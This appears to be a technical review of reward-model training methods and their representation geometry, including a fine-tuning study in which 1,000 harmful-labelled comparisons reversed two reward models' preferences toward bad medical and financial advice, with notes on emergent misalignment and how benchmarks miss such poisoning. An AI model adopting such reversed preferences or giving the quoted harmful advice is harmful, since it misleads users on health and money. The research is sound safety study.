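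On RewardBench, the chosen and rejected responses were closest on average in the reasoning pairs, which also had the smallest gradients, and much farther apart in the chat and safety pairs. In one safety pair, the chosen response refuses a harmful request and the rejected one complies, so the texts have little in common. In one coding pair, both responses are the same function for finding the largest prime factor of n, except that the correct version tests whether the divisor j is prime and the wrong version tests n. RewardBench is a test set, so these gradients show how strongly a model would learn from such pairs if they appeared in training.

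### Reweighting pairs by distance

Xie and colleagues' remedy, NormBT, multiplies each pair's Bradley–Terry loss by the weight

μ / (|d| + ε)

where μ is a running average of the distances in recent batches and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. After each batch, μ keeps 90% of its old value and takes 10% from the batch's mean distance. Training treats the weight as a constant, so the network can't lower its loss merely by moving representations apart to shrink the weight.

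If the running average is 5, NormBT gives the close pair in the example a weight of 5 and the distant pair a weight of 0.5, so both pairs move the head equally far. The distant pair's margin still changes more, by 0.31 compared with 0.03 for the close pair, because the same movement of the head has more effect on a longer difference vector. NormBT reduces the ratio between the two margin changes from 100 to 10.

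The researchers trained both language models on 80,000 comparisons from each of two datasets, Unified-Feedback and Skywork-Reward-Preference. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench in per cent.

| Base model | Training data | Reasoning, standard loss | Reasoning, NormBT | Average, standard loss | Average, NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2b-it | Unified-Feedback | 75.41 | 80.71 | 72.25 | 73.57 |
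| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Unified-Feedback | 71.70 | 76.93 | 75.24 | 76.96 |
| gemma-2b-it | Skywork | 77.46 | 80.71 | 78.63 | 80.12 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Skywork | 67.05 | 74.60 | 80.31 | 81.48 |

(The 75.24 is the published figure, but the model's four section scores average 74.70.) Most of the improvement comes from reasoning. In the last row, accuracy fell by 2.2 points on chat and 1.1 points on safety. A repeat with five random seeds and 40,000 comparisons gave a similar result for gemma-2b-it, with a gain of 5.16 points (± 2.13) on reasoning and 1.46 (± 0.61) on average.

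Xie and colleagues took the RewardBench pairs that only one of the two reward models ranked correctly and sorted them by the distance between the two responses' representations in the original gemma-2b-it. As the explanation predicts, NormBT's additional correct rankings clustered among the close pairs, which connects its gain more directly to the geometry.

The researchers also tried several alternatives on gemma-2b-it with Unified-Feedback.

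| Training method | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Standard loss | 75.41 | 72.25 |
| Standard loss, with gradient clipping | 77.96 | 72.69 |
| Standard loss, with layer normalisation before the head | 73.22 | 72.25 |
| NormBT | 80.71 | 73.57 |
| NormBT with cosine similarity in place of distance | 75.37 | 71.88 |
| NormBT with distance between token-averaged representations | 70.97 | 69.68 |
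| NormBT without the running average | 65.04 | 67.78 |

Gradient clipping caps the size of an update, and layer normalisation puts all representations on a similar scale, but neither changes how much one pair counts relative to another. The poor result without the running average is harder to interpret, because the weight is then 1/|d| and a general rise in distances shrinks every update. Xie and colleagues trained with stochastic gradient descent, where smaller gradients mean smaller steps, so this variant may have done poorly partly because its effective learning rate was too low.

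NormBT may not make reward models much better at spotting subtle errors. RewardBench's reasoning score combines code pairs with mathematics pairs, and Wu and colleagues showed that the answer format in the mathematics pairs gives away the correct solution. Xie and colleagues report only the combined score, so a change in format preference could account for some of the gain. In their tests on RM-Bench, whose pairs differ subtly, overall accuracy rose from 57.87 to 58.98, but accuracy on code stayed at chance (50.19 before, 50.05 after). The gain on RewardBench 2 was larger, from 30.08 to 34.17.

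A small distance can also mean that two responses are near-duplicates and the label is mostly noise. NormBT amplifies these pairs along with the hard, informative ones. Xie and colleagues used curated data without tied ratings, and they warn that noisier data may need more care. InstructGPT's labellers disagreed on about a quarter of comparisons, presumably more often when the responses were similar. On raw human data, the standard loss's weak updates for close pairs may therefore help.

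### Why distances grow

The Bradley–Terry loss pushes the chosen representation along w and the rejected one in the opposite direction, each in proportion to the error. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, tracked the distance between the two in reward models built from Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The average distance and the spread of distances both grew steadily during training, and some pairs ended up much farther apart than average.

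Developers usually initialise the head with random weights that give it a length of about 1, and its length stayed close to that value in four models, each trained with four random seeds. Hong and colleagues explain this by the same product of error and distance. The product stays small because the representations lie close together early in training, when the errors are large, and the errors have shrunk by the time the distances are large.

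With a head of length 1, a pair at distance 1 has a margin of at most 1, so the model's error on it can't fall below 0.27 unless the network moves the two representations apart. This limit partly offsets the imbalance that Xie and colleagues describe, because close pairs keep producing updates after the model has learned the distant ones. Once a pair at distance 10 reaches a margin of 5, its error is 0.007 and its update moves the head by 0.07η, while the pair at distance 1 still moves the head by at least 0.27η.

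### The spread of norms

Hong and colleagues propose that reward models over-optimise mainly because the lengths, or norms, of their representations become too dispersed. They use "over-optimisation" to mean overfitting in the reward model itself, where accuracy keeps rising on data like the training set but stagnates or falls on new prompts and responses.

To test for this, they needed a known standard of correctness. They used ArmoRM, a released reward model, to label responses that 17 language models had written for UltraFeedback, and trained new reward models on 51,200 of these comparisons. Their four test sets combined familiar or new prompts with responses from familiar or new language models. New writers made a large difference. On new prompts, one reward model's rankings had a Kendall's τ of 0.705 with ArmoRM's when the responses came from the 17 familiar models, and 0.587 when they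 came from four others. (Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.)

The researchers also measured norms. With the standard loss, the range of norms differed between the training and test sets, while with their proposed penalty it was narrower and more consistent. But these differences are small. For Llama-3.2-3B, the plotted norms all lie between about 90 and 93. Lengthening a representation by 2% without changing its direction raises its reward by 2%, such as from 3 to 3.06. If the reward head w has length 1 and the representation has a norm of 92, a reward of 3 corresponds to an angle of about 88 degrees between them, and turning the representation by less than 4 degrees changes the reward from 3 to −3. Small changes in direction therefore affect the reward far more than the measured differences in length do, so the spread of norms may accompany overfitting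 without causing much of it.

### The sum-to-zero penalty

The proposed remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, adds to the Bradley–Terry loss

λ × (average reward of all responses in the batch)²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Hong and colleagues intend this to restrain extreme rewards, and they describe each response as receiving a push in proportion to its own reward. But differentiating the formula gives the same push to every response in the batch, in proportion to the batch average. A batch of two pairs with rewards of 101 and 99 and of −99 and −101 averages zero and incurs no penalty at all.

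The penalty can still affect extreme rewards indirectly. Its average over random batches is the square of the overall mean reward plus 1/n times the variance of the pairs' average rewards, where n is the number of pairs per batch. It therefore weakly pulls the rewards for different prompts towards a common level, which comparisons alone do not determine. It does not directly limit the margin within a pair. Eisenstein and colleagues' penalty applies to each pair separately, so it acts more strongly on each prompt's reward level.

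In Hong and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained with the penalty agreed better with ArmoRM on all four test sets than models trained with the standard loss or three other variants. A loss that pushed chosen rewards above zero and rejected rewards below it, which they expected to increase the dispersion, did worse than the standard loss. So did a loss that divided each margin by the size of the two rewards, which removes most of the influence of length. Hong and colleagues conclude that norms carry useful information and that training should restrain them gently instead of removing them.

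They then used the penalty to train Llama-3.1-8B on Skywork's 80,000 comparisons and compared the resulting model with Skywork's own reward model, which uses the standard loss. On RM-Bench, the correct answer has the more elaborate style in easy pairs, the incorrect answer has it in hard pairs, and the styles match in normal pairs.

| Strength of penalty (λ) | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
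| 0 (Skywork's model) | 88.4 | 74.0 | 47.8 | 70.1 |
| 0.001 | 85.0 | 73.5 | 52.1 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | 81.9 | 72.5 | 55.7 | 70.0 |

Accuracy rises on hard pairs but falls on easy ones, and falls slightly on normal ones. This looks like a weaker preference for elaborate style, with no improvement in telling right from wrong. A policy trained with the λ = 0.001 model wrote much shorter responses than one trained with Skywork's model, averaging 1,337 in length against 2,180. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark that corrects for length, was 9.02% against 8.41%. A weaker preference for style can be valuable even without that improvement, since Hong and colleagues cite evidence that accuracy on hard pairs best predicts how well a policy performs after training.

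They also report the effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions over which a set of representations spreads. (It is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values after they are scaled to sum to 1, so two equal singular values give a rank of 2.) For Skywork's model, the effective rank was 23.3 on the training data and 33.8 on RM-Bench. For the model with the penalty, it was 33.5 and 33.6. The standard loss seems to have squeezed the training texts into fewer directions than new texts occupy. The two models come from different teams, though, so other differences in training could contribute.

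Hong and colleagues measured the geometry directly, but they didn't isolate the spread of norms as the cause of better generalisation. Xie and colleagues tested the same penalty on gemma-2b-it and found no benefit. With the penalty, the average RewardBench score went from 72.25 to 72.23, and reasoning accuracy fell from 75.41 to 74.40. The penalty may help more in larger models, as Hong and colleagues found within each model family.

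### Keeping the language model's representations

An older approach tries to stop training from damaging the representations in the first place. A new scalar head starts with random weights, so the first updates push chosen and rejected responses apart along an arbitrary direction. Earlier theoretical work had shown that fine-tuning with a random head can distort a pretrained network's features and make it less accurate on unfamiliar data. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, therefore kept the language model's original output layer alongside the scalar head. Both read the same hidden states, and training minimises

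(1 − α) × Bradley–Terry loss + α × text-generation loss

where α sets the balance. In the version that worked most reliably, the text-generation loss rewards the model for giving the chosen response a high probability. The hidden states must then remain useful for predicting text while the network learns to score it.

The researchers trained gemma-2b-it on Unified-Feedback and tested it on held-out data and on two unfamiliar datasets. They also trained a reward model on top of a frozen network. The table gives accuracy in percent.

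| Training comparisons | Test data | Frozen network | Standard training | With text-generation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | Unified-Feedback | 63.9 | 68.8 | 71.5 |
| 40,000 | HHH-Alignment | 68.6 | 70.3 | 78.7 |
| 40,000 | MT-Bench | 68.2 | 69.1 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | Unified-Feedback | 63.8 | 72.1 | 73.2 |
| 400,000 | HHH-Alignment | 66.4 | 73.4 | 79.8 |
| 400,000 | MT-Bench | 69.5 | 71.2 | 73.4 |

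The text-generation loss helped most on HHH-Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. This fits the idea that the loss preserves general structure, but the evidence is indirect. Yang and colleagues infer the benefit to the hidden states from better accuracy, and they did not measure how far the representations moved in these comparisons. The extra loss could also help in other ways, such as by making it harder for the network to fit noise in the labels.

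The frozen network's results bear on the theory's assumption of fixed representations. Ten times more data didn't improve its accuracy on Unified-Feedback, even though its nonlinear head can use more information than a linear one. With standard training, the same increase in data raised accuracy by 3.3 points. This small model's original representations therefore seem to lack information needed for preference learning, or to hold it in a form that the head couldn't use. Razin and colleagues' Persona experiment was a much easier case.

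Most later methods act on scores or on the weights of training pairs instead of constraining hidden states. Wu and colleagues' paraphrase penalty, for example, compares scores. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) compares a released model that uses Yang and colleagues' method with Skywork's standard one on RM-Bench. Yang and colleagues' model averaged 68.2 against Skywork's 70.2, scoring higher on code (57.8 against 53.2) and lower on chat (62.7 against 69.3). Different teams trained the two models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the text-generation loss.

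The 2026 paper's own reward model reads example comparisons before it scores a new pair, and its average score rose from 60.5 with one example to 70.8 with 64. Its loss penalizes departures from an even split between the two responses. With one example and a penalty strength of 0.1, the loss is lowest when the model gives the chosen response a probability of 11/12, a margin of about 2.4. The Bradley–Terry loss has no finite best margin, so the penalty should also reduce the pressure on representations to move apart, but the researchers measured only accuracy and calibration, not distances.

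### Rewards that ignore the prompt

Larger margins don't help on new prompts if they come from the responses alone. Training data usually contain each pair of responses under only one prompt, so a reward model can rank the pair correctly without using the prompt. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested QRM-Llama3-8B, a released reward model, for this by taking response pairs from two of its training datasets and replacing each prompt with others drawn at random. The reward gaps stayed centred on their original values.

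This isn't always a fault. A garbled response is worse than a clear one under almost any prompt, and a random prompt usually makes both responses irrelevant. It is a fault when a different prompt should reverse the preference, for instance by asking for a shorter answer.

Mao and colleagues split each reward gap into a prompt-free part, which depends only on the two responses, and a prompt-related part, which is the remainder. The constant that comparisons leave open for each prompt cancels when a model compares two responses, but the prompt-free part doesn't. The researchers define the prompt-free gap as the number c for which

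average over prompts of σ(gap under that prompt − c) = 1/2

Without the prompt-free gap, the model would favour neither response on average. This average gives more weight to prompts more likely to produce the two responses. The definition comes from an optimisation problem in information theory, which requires the prompt-related preference to carry no information about the prompt-free one.

If three equally weighted prompts give gaps of 3, 1 and −1, the prompt-free gap is 1, and the prompt-related gap under the first prompt is 2. If the first gap is 9 instead of 3, the mean gap rises to 3, but the prompt-free gap rises only to about 1.35. One extreme prompt therefore has limited influence. Since the average falls steadily as c increases, a simple search finds the right value of c without training another model.

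During training, Mao and colleagues prioritize pairs with small or negative prompt-free gaps. Raising the margin of such a pair either teaches the model something about the prompt or weakens a bias against the chosen response. They set aside pairs with large prompt-free gaps and return them to the pool a limited number of times. Like NormBT, this method changes how much each pair counts, but it uses a component of the reward instead of the representation distance.

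The researchers created conflicts between prompts and responses using comparisons from SHP, a public preference dataset. For half of the comparisons, they added a copy in which the prompt also asked for the shortest or the longest possible response, whichever made the originally rejected response the better one. A reward model built from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct averaged 52.0 on RewardBench after training on the original data, 46.4 after ordinary training on the mixture, and 51.6 with prioritisation. In a second test, the chosen response was the longer one in 80% of training pairs, and prioritisation raised the average from 50.6 to 55.8. All these averages are close to chance, so the results are more useful for understanding how the bias arises than for building a good reward model.

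A larger experiment used 300,000 comparisons from a broader collection to test ordinary training, prioritisation and RRM, a rival method that adds artificial prompt–response pairs to the data. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, average accuracy on RewardBench was 72% after ordinary training, 77% with RRM and 82% with prioritisation. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, the figures were 66%, 70% and 75%. Prioritisation relies on the reward being the sum of its two parts, which may not be true of every model. Mao and colleagues therefore use the split only to select training pairs, not to score responses.

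The results were all calculated from reward gaps, without measuring the geometry of the hidden states. A constant gap across prompts implies only that the difference vector has the same component along w for each prompt. The vector could still change in other directions, in which case the network would represent how well a response fits its prompt, but the head would not use that information. If the vector barely changed, retraining the head alone couldn't solve the problem. A linear probe trained to distinguish matched from mismatched prompt-response pairs would help to tell these cases apart.

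## A fine-tuning experiment that reversed a reward model's preferences

The training methods above changed accuracy by a few points, and most of those studies inferred the geometry from scores. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, produced a much larger change and measured the representations before and after training. They took two reward models that strongly preferred sound advice and trained each on 1,000 comparisons about one subject, with the harmful answer labelled as better. Afterwards, the models preferred harmful advice on seven other subjects as well.

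Language models show a similar effect, known as emergent misalignment. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on programs with security holes, and the models began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear when the programs were secure, or when the data presented the insecure code as educational. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues got the same result from bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They also used a sparse autoencoder to find a direction in GPT-4o's middle layer that was active in all the misaligned models. Adding this direction to the original model's representations caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' representations suppressed the misalignment. Puri and Prakash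 looked for similarly broad effects of narrow fine-tuning in reward models.

### Two models, two harmful datasets and a control

Both reward models belong to the *Skywork-Reward-V2* series, which Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained with the plain Bradley–Terry loss on 26 million curated comparisons. One is built on Llama-3.1-8B and the other on Qwen3-8B. Because they share a developer and a training recipe, we can't tell from them whether other reward models would behave the same way.

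Puri and Prakash fine-tuned each model separately on medical and on financial comparisons. They made one pass through the data, in 63 steps of about 16 comparisons each. They mostly used LoRA, which freezes the network's original weights and trains small added matrices, but they trained the scalar head in full.

Language models wrote all the text. In one medical prompt, a parent describes a two-year-old's first seizure, which came with a fever. Both responses identify a probable febrile seizure. The sound one says a doctor needs to see the child that day, and the harmful one says there is usually no need to rush to an emergency department. In a financial example, the harmful response advises a 27-year-old to give up employer pension contributions to pay off a credit card sooner. It claims that a month's interest exceeds a year of contributions, but the interest is about $200 a month and the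 contributions are worth several thousand dollars a year.

The researchers tried to rule out simpler rules that a model might learn from such pairs. The prompts state no belief or plan, so the model can't learn to prefer the harmful response for agreeing with the user. Half of the harmful responses recommend a dangerous action and half discourage a necessary one, so a general preference for action or for caution doesn't fit the labels. The harmful responses are also slightly shorter than the sound ones, by 6% in the medical data and 9% in the financial data.

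The control experiment trained the reward model on 1,000 medical comparisons in which both responses are sound and the politer one is chosen. Before training, the model showed little preference between them, favoring the politer one in 40% of pairs. The control pairs are less closely matched than those in the harmful datasets, because the chosen responses are 29% longer, contain 37% more hedging words and tend to leave out specifics, such as the possible causes of a headache.

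### The reversal across subjects

The test set has 799 pairs of responses across eight subjects. Before fine-tuning, the Qwen model scored the sound response higher in every pair, by 20.7 on average. The Llama model's average gap was 37.06. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each fine-tuned model scored the harmful response higher.

| Test subject | Llama, medical training | Llama, financial training | Qwen, medical training | Qwen, financial training |
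|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 99 | 97 | 100 | 99 |
| Financial | 83 | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Career | 86 | 98 | 91 | 98 |
| Home safety | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| Legal | 97 | 100 | 98 | 98 |
| Relationships | 55 | 90 | 69 | 90 |
| Sports | 95 | 98 | 99 | 95 |
| Technology and security | 86 | 98 | 85 | 89 |
| All | 87.6 | 97.6 | 91.5 | 95.7 |

For the Llama model with financial training, the paper's tables give two overall figures, 97.6% and 95.5%. Only 97.6% matches the average of the eight subjects, so it is the one to use. Excluding each model's training subject, the averages are 86.0%, 97.3%, 90.3% and 95.1%.

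After politeness training, which served as the control, the Llama model preferred the harmful response in 9.5% of pairs and the Qwen model in 7.3%. The reversal therefore needs harmful labels, but the control also has some effect. When the researchers trained all the Llama model's weights instead of using LoRA, it preferred the harmful response in 92.6% of pairs after medical training and 19.4% after politeness training. On medical test pairs, the rate after politeness training reached 40%.

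Almost all of these results come from single runs. The researchers repeated one with 1,500 comparisons and found the same reversal, but this changed both the amount of data and the number of training steps. A different language model wrote the test pairs, so the reward models can't have relied on quirks of the model that wrote the training pairs. The test prompts cover new subjects, but the same method produced both sets of prompts, and both contain only one kind of harm, plausible bad advice.

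### Open-ended questions

The reversal was weaker on a second test set of 800 pairs of responses to eight open-ended questions from the research on language models. After financial training, the Qwen model preferred the harmful response in 51.0% of these pairs and the Llama model in 36.9%. After medical training, the Qwen model preferred it in 23.7%.

These averages combine very different results for different questions. With financial training, the Qwen model preferred the harmful response in every pair for the question about a husband, in 98% of pairs for the one about making money quickly, and in only 13% for the one about historical figures. With medical training, the rates were 97%, 41% and 3%, respectively. The first two questions are the most similar to the training prompts, in which somebody describes a situation and wants advice. The models seem to have learned to prefer harmful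 advice specifically, rather than harm in general.

### What a benchmark would have caught

A developer who checked these models on RewardBench 2 would have seen a modest decline.

| Model | Safety | Precise instruction following | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 96.3 | 65.3 | 83.8 |
| Llama, financial training | 89.8 | 55.6 | 79.0 |
| Llama, medical training | 85.3 | 53.4 | 78.5 |
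| Qwen, original | 94.0 | 49.4 | 77.9 |
| Qwen, financial training | 82.2 | 44.1 | 74.8 |
| Qwen, medical training | 81.8 | 44.4 | 74.4 |

Both reversed Llama models still score higher than the original Qwen model. The safety scores fall by 7 to 12 points. That drop might prompt a closer look, but it doesn't show that the model now prefers bad medical advice almost every time, partly because RewardBench 2 contains other kinds of harm.

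The benchmark also measures only how responses are ranked, not the size of the reward gaps between them. Across its sections, the spread of the Llama model's rewards shrank by a factor of three to six after every kind of fine-tuning, including the politeness control. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports a similar difference between margin and accuracy in reward models trained on randomly corrupted labels. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the average margin of a small encoder model, and swapping 33% did the same for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, while pairwise accuracy changed differently. Checking average margins takes little computation and would have detected a change in Puri and Prakash's experiment, but it would also have flagged the politeness control.

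### Reward models against language models

Puri and Prakash conclude that reward models are more vulnerable to this reversal than the language models they are built from. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on the same comparisons using either supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches a model to write the chosen responses, or DPO, which trains it as an implicit reward model. They counted how often each language model gave the harmful response a higher probability per token.

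| Model tested | Llama, medical | Llama, financial | Qwen, medical | Qwen, financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original language model | 24.8% | 24.8% | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Language model after SFT | 54.2% | 56.1% | 46.3% | 47.4% |
| Language model after DPO | 66.8% | 71.2% | 30.0% | 30.9% |
| Reward model after fine-tuning | 87.6% | 97.6% | 91.5% | 95.7% |

The difference is large, but the measure is less suited to the DPO models. A response's probability depends on how ordinary its wording is as well as on its advice, which is presumably why the untrained models already favour the harmful response in about a quarter of pairs. DPO also raises the probability of chosen responses only relative to the reference model, which the test ignores. A DPO model could therefore have learned the harmful preference thoroughly and still give many sound responses the higher probability, because it did so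 before training. Scoring the DPO models by their implicit reward would be fairer. The table also shows little about what the language models would write, which is what researchers normally use to measure emergent misalignment.

### Compression at the scored token

The first geometric change is that the representations of sound and harmful responses move closer together. Puri and Prakash measured the angle between the two final-layer representations in each test pair.

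| Model | Original | Politeness training | Medical training | Financial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, scored token | 27.6° | 4.0° | 3.6° | 4.0° |
| Llama, average over response tokens | 28.9° | 23.9° | 22.3° | 22.5° |
| Qwen, scored token | 31.3° | 8.0° | 11.8° | 11.7° |
| Qwen, average over response tokens | 17.9° | 13.2° | 11.2° | 13.1° |

The angle at the scored token shrinks as much in the control as in the harmful runs, and in the Qwen model it shrinks more in the control. Training the whole Llama network brings the angle to about 3.5 degrees with both the control and the medical data. The change is concentrated at the scored token. Averaged over the response, the representations remain much further apart, so the network still distinguishes the two answers as it processes them, but less of the distinction reaches the end.

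Most of the separation that the Llama model lost was at right angles to the reward head, so it never affected the score. Before politeness training, the model's representations have a length of about 146, so an angle of 27.6 degrees puts the two responses in a pair about 70 units apart. The head has a length of 0.99, so the average reward gap of 37.06 corresponds to a separation of about 37 units along the head, which leaves nearly 60 at right angles to it. Afterward, the responses are about 10 units apart, with a separation of 3 along the head.

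In the Qwen model, politeness training reduced the average gap in favour of the sound response from 20.74 to 3.11, a factor of nearly seven, but reduced the standard deviation of the gaps only from 7.39 to 2.21, a factor of about three. The gaps therefore didn't shrink uniformly, which would have kept every ranking intact. If they follow a bell curve, 8% of them should now favour the harmful response, and the observed figure is 7.3%. The same calculation for the fully trained Llama control gives 19.5%, against an observed 19.4%. Puri and Prakash suggest a more specific cause for the control's errors, since politeness training makes the Llama model more favourable to hedged answers and the harmful test responses contain more hedging. Both explanations could be true, because a small bias matters more when the gaps are small.

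### From angles to margins

Fine-tuning also changes each class's angle to the head. The class nearer the head has the higher average reward. In the original Llama model, the centroid of the sound responses lies 77.9 degrees from the head and the centroid of the harmful ones 92.8 degrees, a gap of 14.9 degrees. Politeness training narrows the gap to 1.19 degrees, with the sound responses still nearer. The harmful responses are nearer by 1.05 degrees after medical training and by 1.42 degrees after financial training. In the Qwen model, the original gap of 9.0 degrees shrinks to 1.38 degrees in the control, while in the harmful runs the harmful responses become nearer by 1.18 to 1.27 degrees.

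Puri and Prakash call this a content-specific rotation and say that it causes the reversed preference. But the average reward of a class is |w| |h| cos α, where w is the head, h is the class's centroid, and α is the angle between them. Fine-tuning hardly changes the lengths of the centroids. It also hardly changes the head, which turns by less than half a degree in every run and, in the Llama model, goes from a length of 0.992 to no less than 0.989. So only a change in α can change the average reward much.

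The original Llama model's angles and average gap give the value of the product |w| |h|:

37.06 = |w| |h| (cos 77.9° − cos 92.8°) = |w| |h| × 0.2585

so |w| |h| is about 143. Near a right angle, the difference between two cosines is almost exactly the difference between the angles in radians. The reward gaps after fine-tuning should therefore be

- politeness: 143.4 × 1.19 × π/180 = 2.98 in favour of the sound response
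- medical: 143.4 × 1.05 × π/180 = 2.63 in favour of the harmful response
- financial: 143.4 × 1.42 × π/180 = 3.55 in favour of the harmful response

These are the average margins the paper reports. The Qwen model's lengths and cosines reproduce its margins in the same way. The agreement confirms that the measurements are consistent, but it also means that the reversed angle and the reversed reward are the same result expressed in two ways. Explaining the reversal would require identifying what in the network moved the representations, such as particular layers or attention heads.

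The compression is a separate finding, since the angle between two responses includes all the directions that the head ignores.

### After ten steps

After 10 of the 63 training steps, or about 160 comparisons, the models still preferred the sound response nearly every time. The Llama model chose the harmful one in 8.1% of pairs with medical training and 3.3% with financial training, and the Qwen model did so in less than 1%. But the average margin had already fallen from 37.06 to 8.33 and 9.12 in the Llama model, and from 20.74 to 5.86 and 6.68 in the Qwen model. Puri and Prakash report that the gap between the angles shrank by 70% for Llama and 60% for Qwen, though the reduction calculated from the margins is slightly larger.

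On this basis they describe two stages, first compression and then a shift in a direction set by the content of the data. The order of changes in the angles to the head is weak evidence for this, because a margin that moves smoothly from 37 in favour of sound advice to 3 in favour of harmful advice must pass through 8 whatever the mechanism. The better evidence is that the two representations in a pair had also drawn together by step 10, and that politeness training produces the same compression but no further change.

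The experiment doesn't establish that a reversal requires compression. Puri and Prakash propose testing this with a penalty that preserves the original margins. But a model that keeps its 37-point preference for sound advice can't reverse it, so the penalty would have to preserve the distance between the representations and let the sign of the margin change.

### A possible cause of the compression

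None of the comparisons in politeness training contains harmful advice, so nothing in that training pushes the model's representations of sound and harmful advice closer together. Hong and colleagues also found that ordinary Bradley–Terry training tends to push the representations of responses apart.

One possible explanation is a second term in the loss. Puri and Prakash used the reward-centring penalty introduced by Eisenstein and colleagues, which penalises the square of the sum of a pair's two rewards. They set its coefficient to 0.01, the value recommended in *Reward Modeling*, Hugging Face's documentation for a common training library. The library leaves the penalty off by default.

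In the original Llama model, sound test responses have an average reward of about 30. If the control's training responses score about the same, the penalty on each pair starts at 0.01 × 60² = 36, while the Bradley–Terry loss for two nearly tied responses is about 0.7. The penalty's gradient with respect to each reward is then 0.02 × 60 = 1.2, which lowers both rewards, while the Bradley–Terry gradient never exceeds 1 in magnitude. Early in the control run, the model would mainly learn to give sound answers lower scores.

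The results fit this account. After each kind of fine-tuning, the average reward of each class in the Llama model lies within 3 points of zero, so all the angles end up close to 90 degrees. But the penalty acts only on the rewards, so it doesn't by itself explain why the responses also drew together in directions perpendicular to the head. Repeating the control without the penalty would resolve much of this uncertainty, and the paper reports no such run. Until someone does one, the claim that preference fine-tuning compresses representations regardless of its content should be limited to fine-tuning with this loss.

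### Why the preference spreads

In the simplified theory of Razin and colleagues, a preference transfers to a new prompt when the difference vectors of the old and new pairs point in similar directions. They appear to do so in the original Llama model. Across all eight subjects, sound and harmful responses each typically lie less than 10 degrees from the centroid of their own group. Because the two responses in a pair are 27.6 degrees apart, these narrow clusters must be well separated, so most difference vectors point in similar directions. The average cosine between difference vectors from different prompts is about 0.8 if the scatter of the two responses in a pair is unrelated, and nearly 0.6 under the least favourable assumption about the scatter.

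So the original model already separated good advice from bad in much the same way for a tax question as for a fever, and training that reverses the separation in one subject can be expected to affect the others. But the mechanism can't be the one in the theory, where only the head moves. In the experiment the head turned by half a degree, which could change the margin of a typical pair by at most about 0.6, and the total change was about 40. Nearly all of that change came from the network's effect on the representations. Puri and Prakash note that a higher learning rate or a longer run might move the head more.

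Studies of language models also suggest shared structure. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that narrow fine-tuning shifted representations in moderately to highly similar ways on training prompts and unrelated evaluation prompts. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked the attention heads in three separate fine-tunes of a small Qwen model by their contribution to a misalignment direction. Three of the five highest-ranked heads were the same in every fine-tune. Similar measurements on the reversed reward models could help explain the rotation.

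### Training a policy on the reversed model

Someone could publish a reward model like this one, and developers who trusted its benchmark scores could then train a policy with it. Puri and Prakash did not train a policy, so the harm to a policy remains a guess.

The closest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who trained the reasoning model o3-mini by reinforcement learning in four domains with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. The model became misaligned on unrelated questions, and a version without safety training became more misaligned. Their grader was a language model instructed to reward bad answers, which gives a less noisy signal than a reward model that learned the preference from 1,000 examples.

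A policy also learns only from the responses it writes. If a well-behaved language model almost never gives dangerous advice, the reversed reward model has little to reward. Puri and Prakash cite work by Magnus Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) in which a short round of supervised fine-tuning solved this problem in open models.

The compression of rewards might also weaken the effect. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward as the policy moves away from its starting point. The original Llama model favoured sound advice by 37 points on average, while the reversed models favour harmful advice by about 3. At the same penalty strength, the reversed models would therefore push a policy towards harmful advice about a twelfth as strongly as the original pushed it away. Some algorithms rescale the rewards within each group of responses, which would cancel this weakening.

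## What can be observed in released reward models

Anyone who downloads a reward model can run texts through it and record the hidden representations and scores without training anything. These measurements take little compute, so they cover far more models than fine-tuning experiments do. They can show that two properties occur together in a model, but usually not that one causes the other.

### ArmoRM's nineteen scores

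Most released reward models return a single number. ArmoRM computes that number from 19 attribute scores, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) describes how ArmoRM's developers started with a Llama-3 8B reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. They froze the network and used ordinary linear regression on its stored representations to fit a new linear layer, with one weight vector per attribute. A small gating network uses the prompt to set how much each attribute counts.

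If wᵢ is the weight vector of attribute i and gᵢ(x) is the weight that the gating network gives it for prompt x, the reward is

r(x, y) = g₁(x) (w₁ · h) + … + g₁₉(x) (w₁₉ · h) = w(x) · h

where w(x) is the weighted sum of the 19 vectors. For any one prompt, ArmoRM therefore works like a reward model with a single head, but the head's direction can change from prompt to prompt.

Suppose there are only two attributes, correctness with the vector (1, 0) and harmlessness with the vector (0, 1). Response A is at (3, 1) and response B is at (1, 4). If the gating network gives correctness a weight of 0.9 and harmlessness 0.1, as it might for a mathematics question, A scores 2.8 and B scores 1.3. If the weights are 0.3 and 0.7, A scores 1.6 and B scores 3.1, so the ranking reverses even though both representations stay the same.

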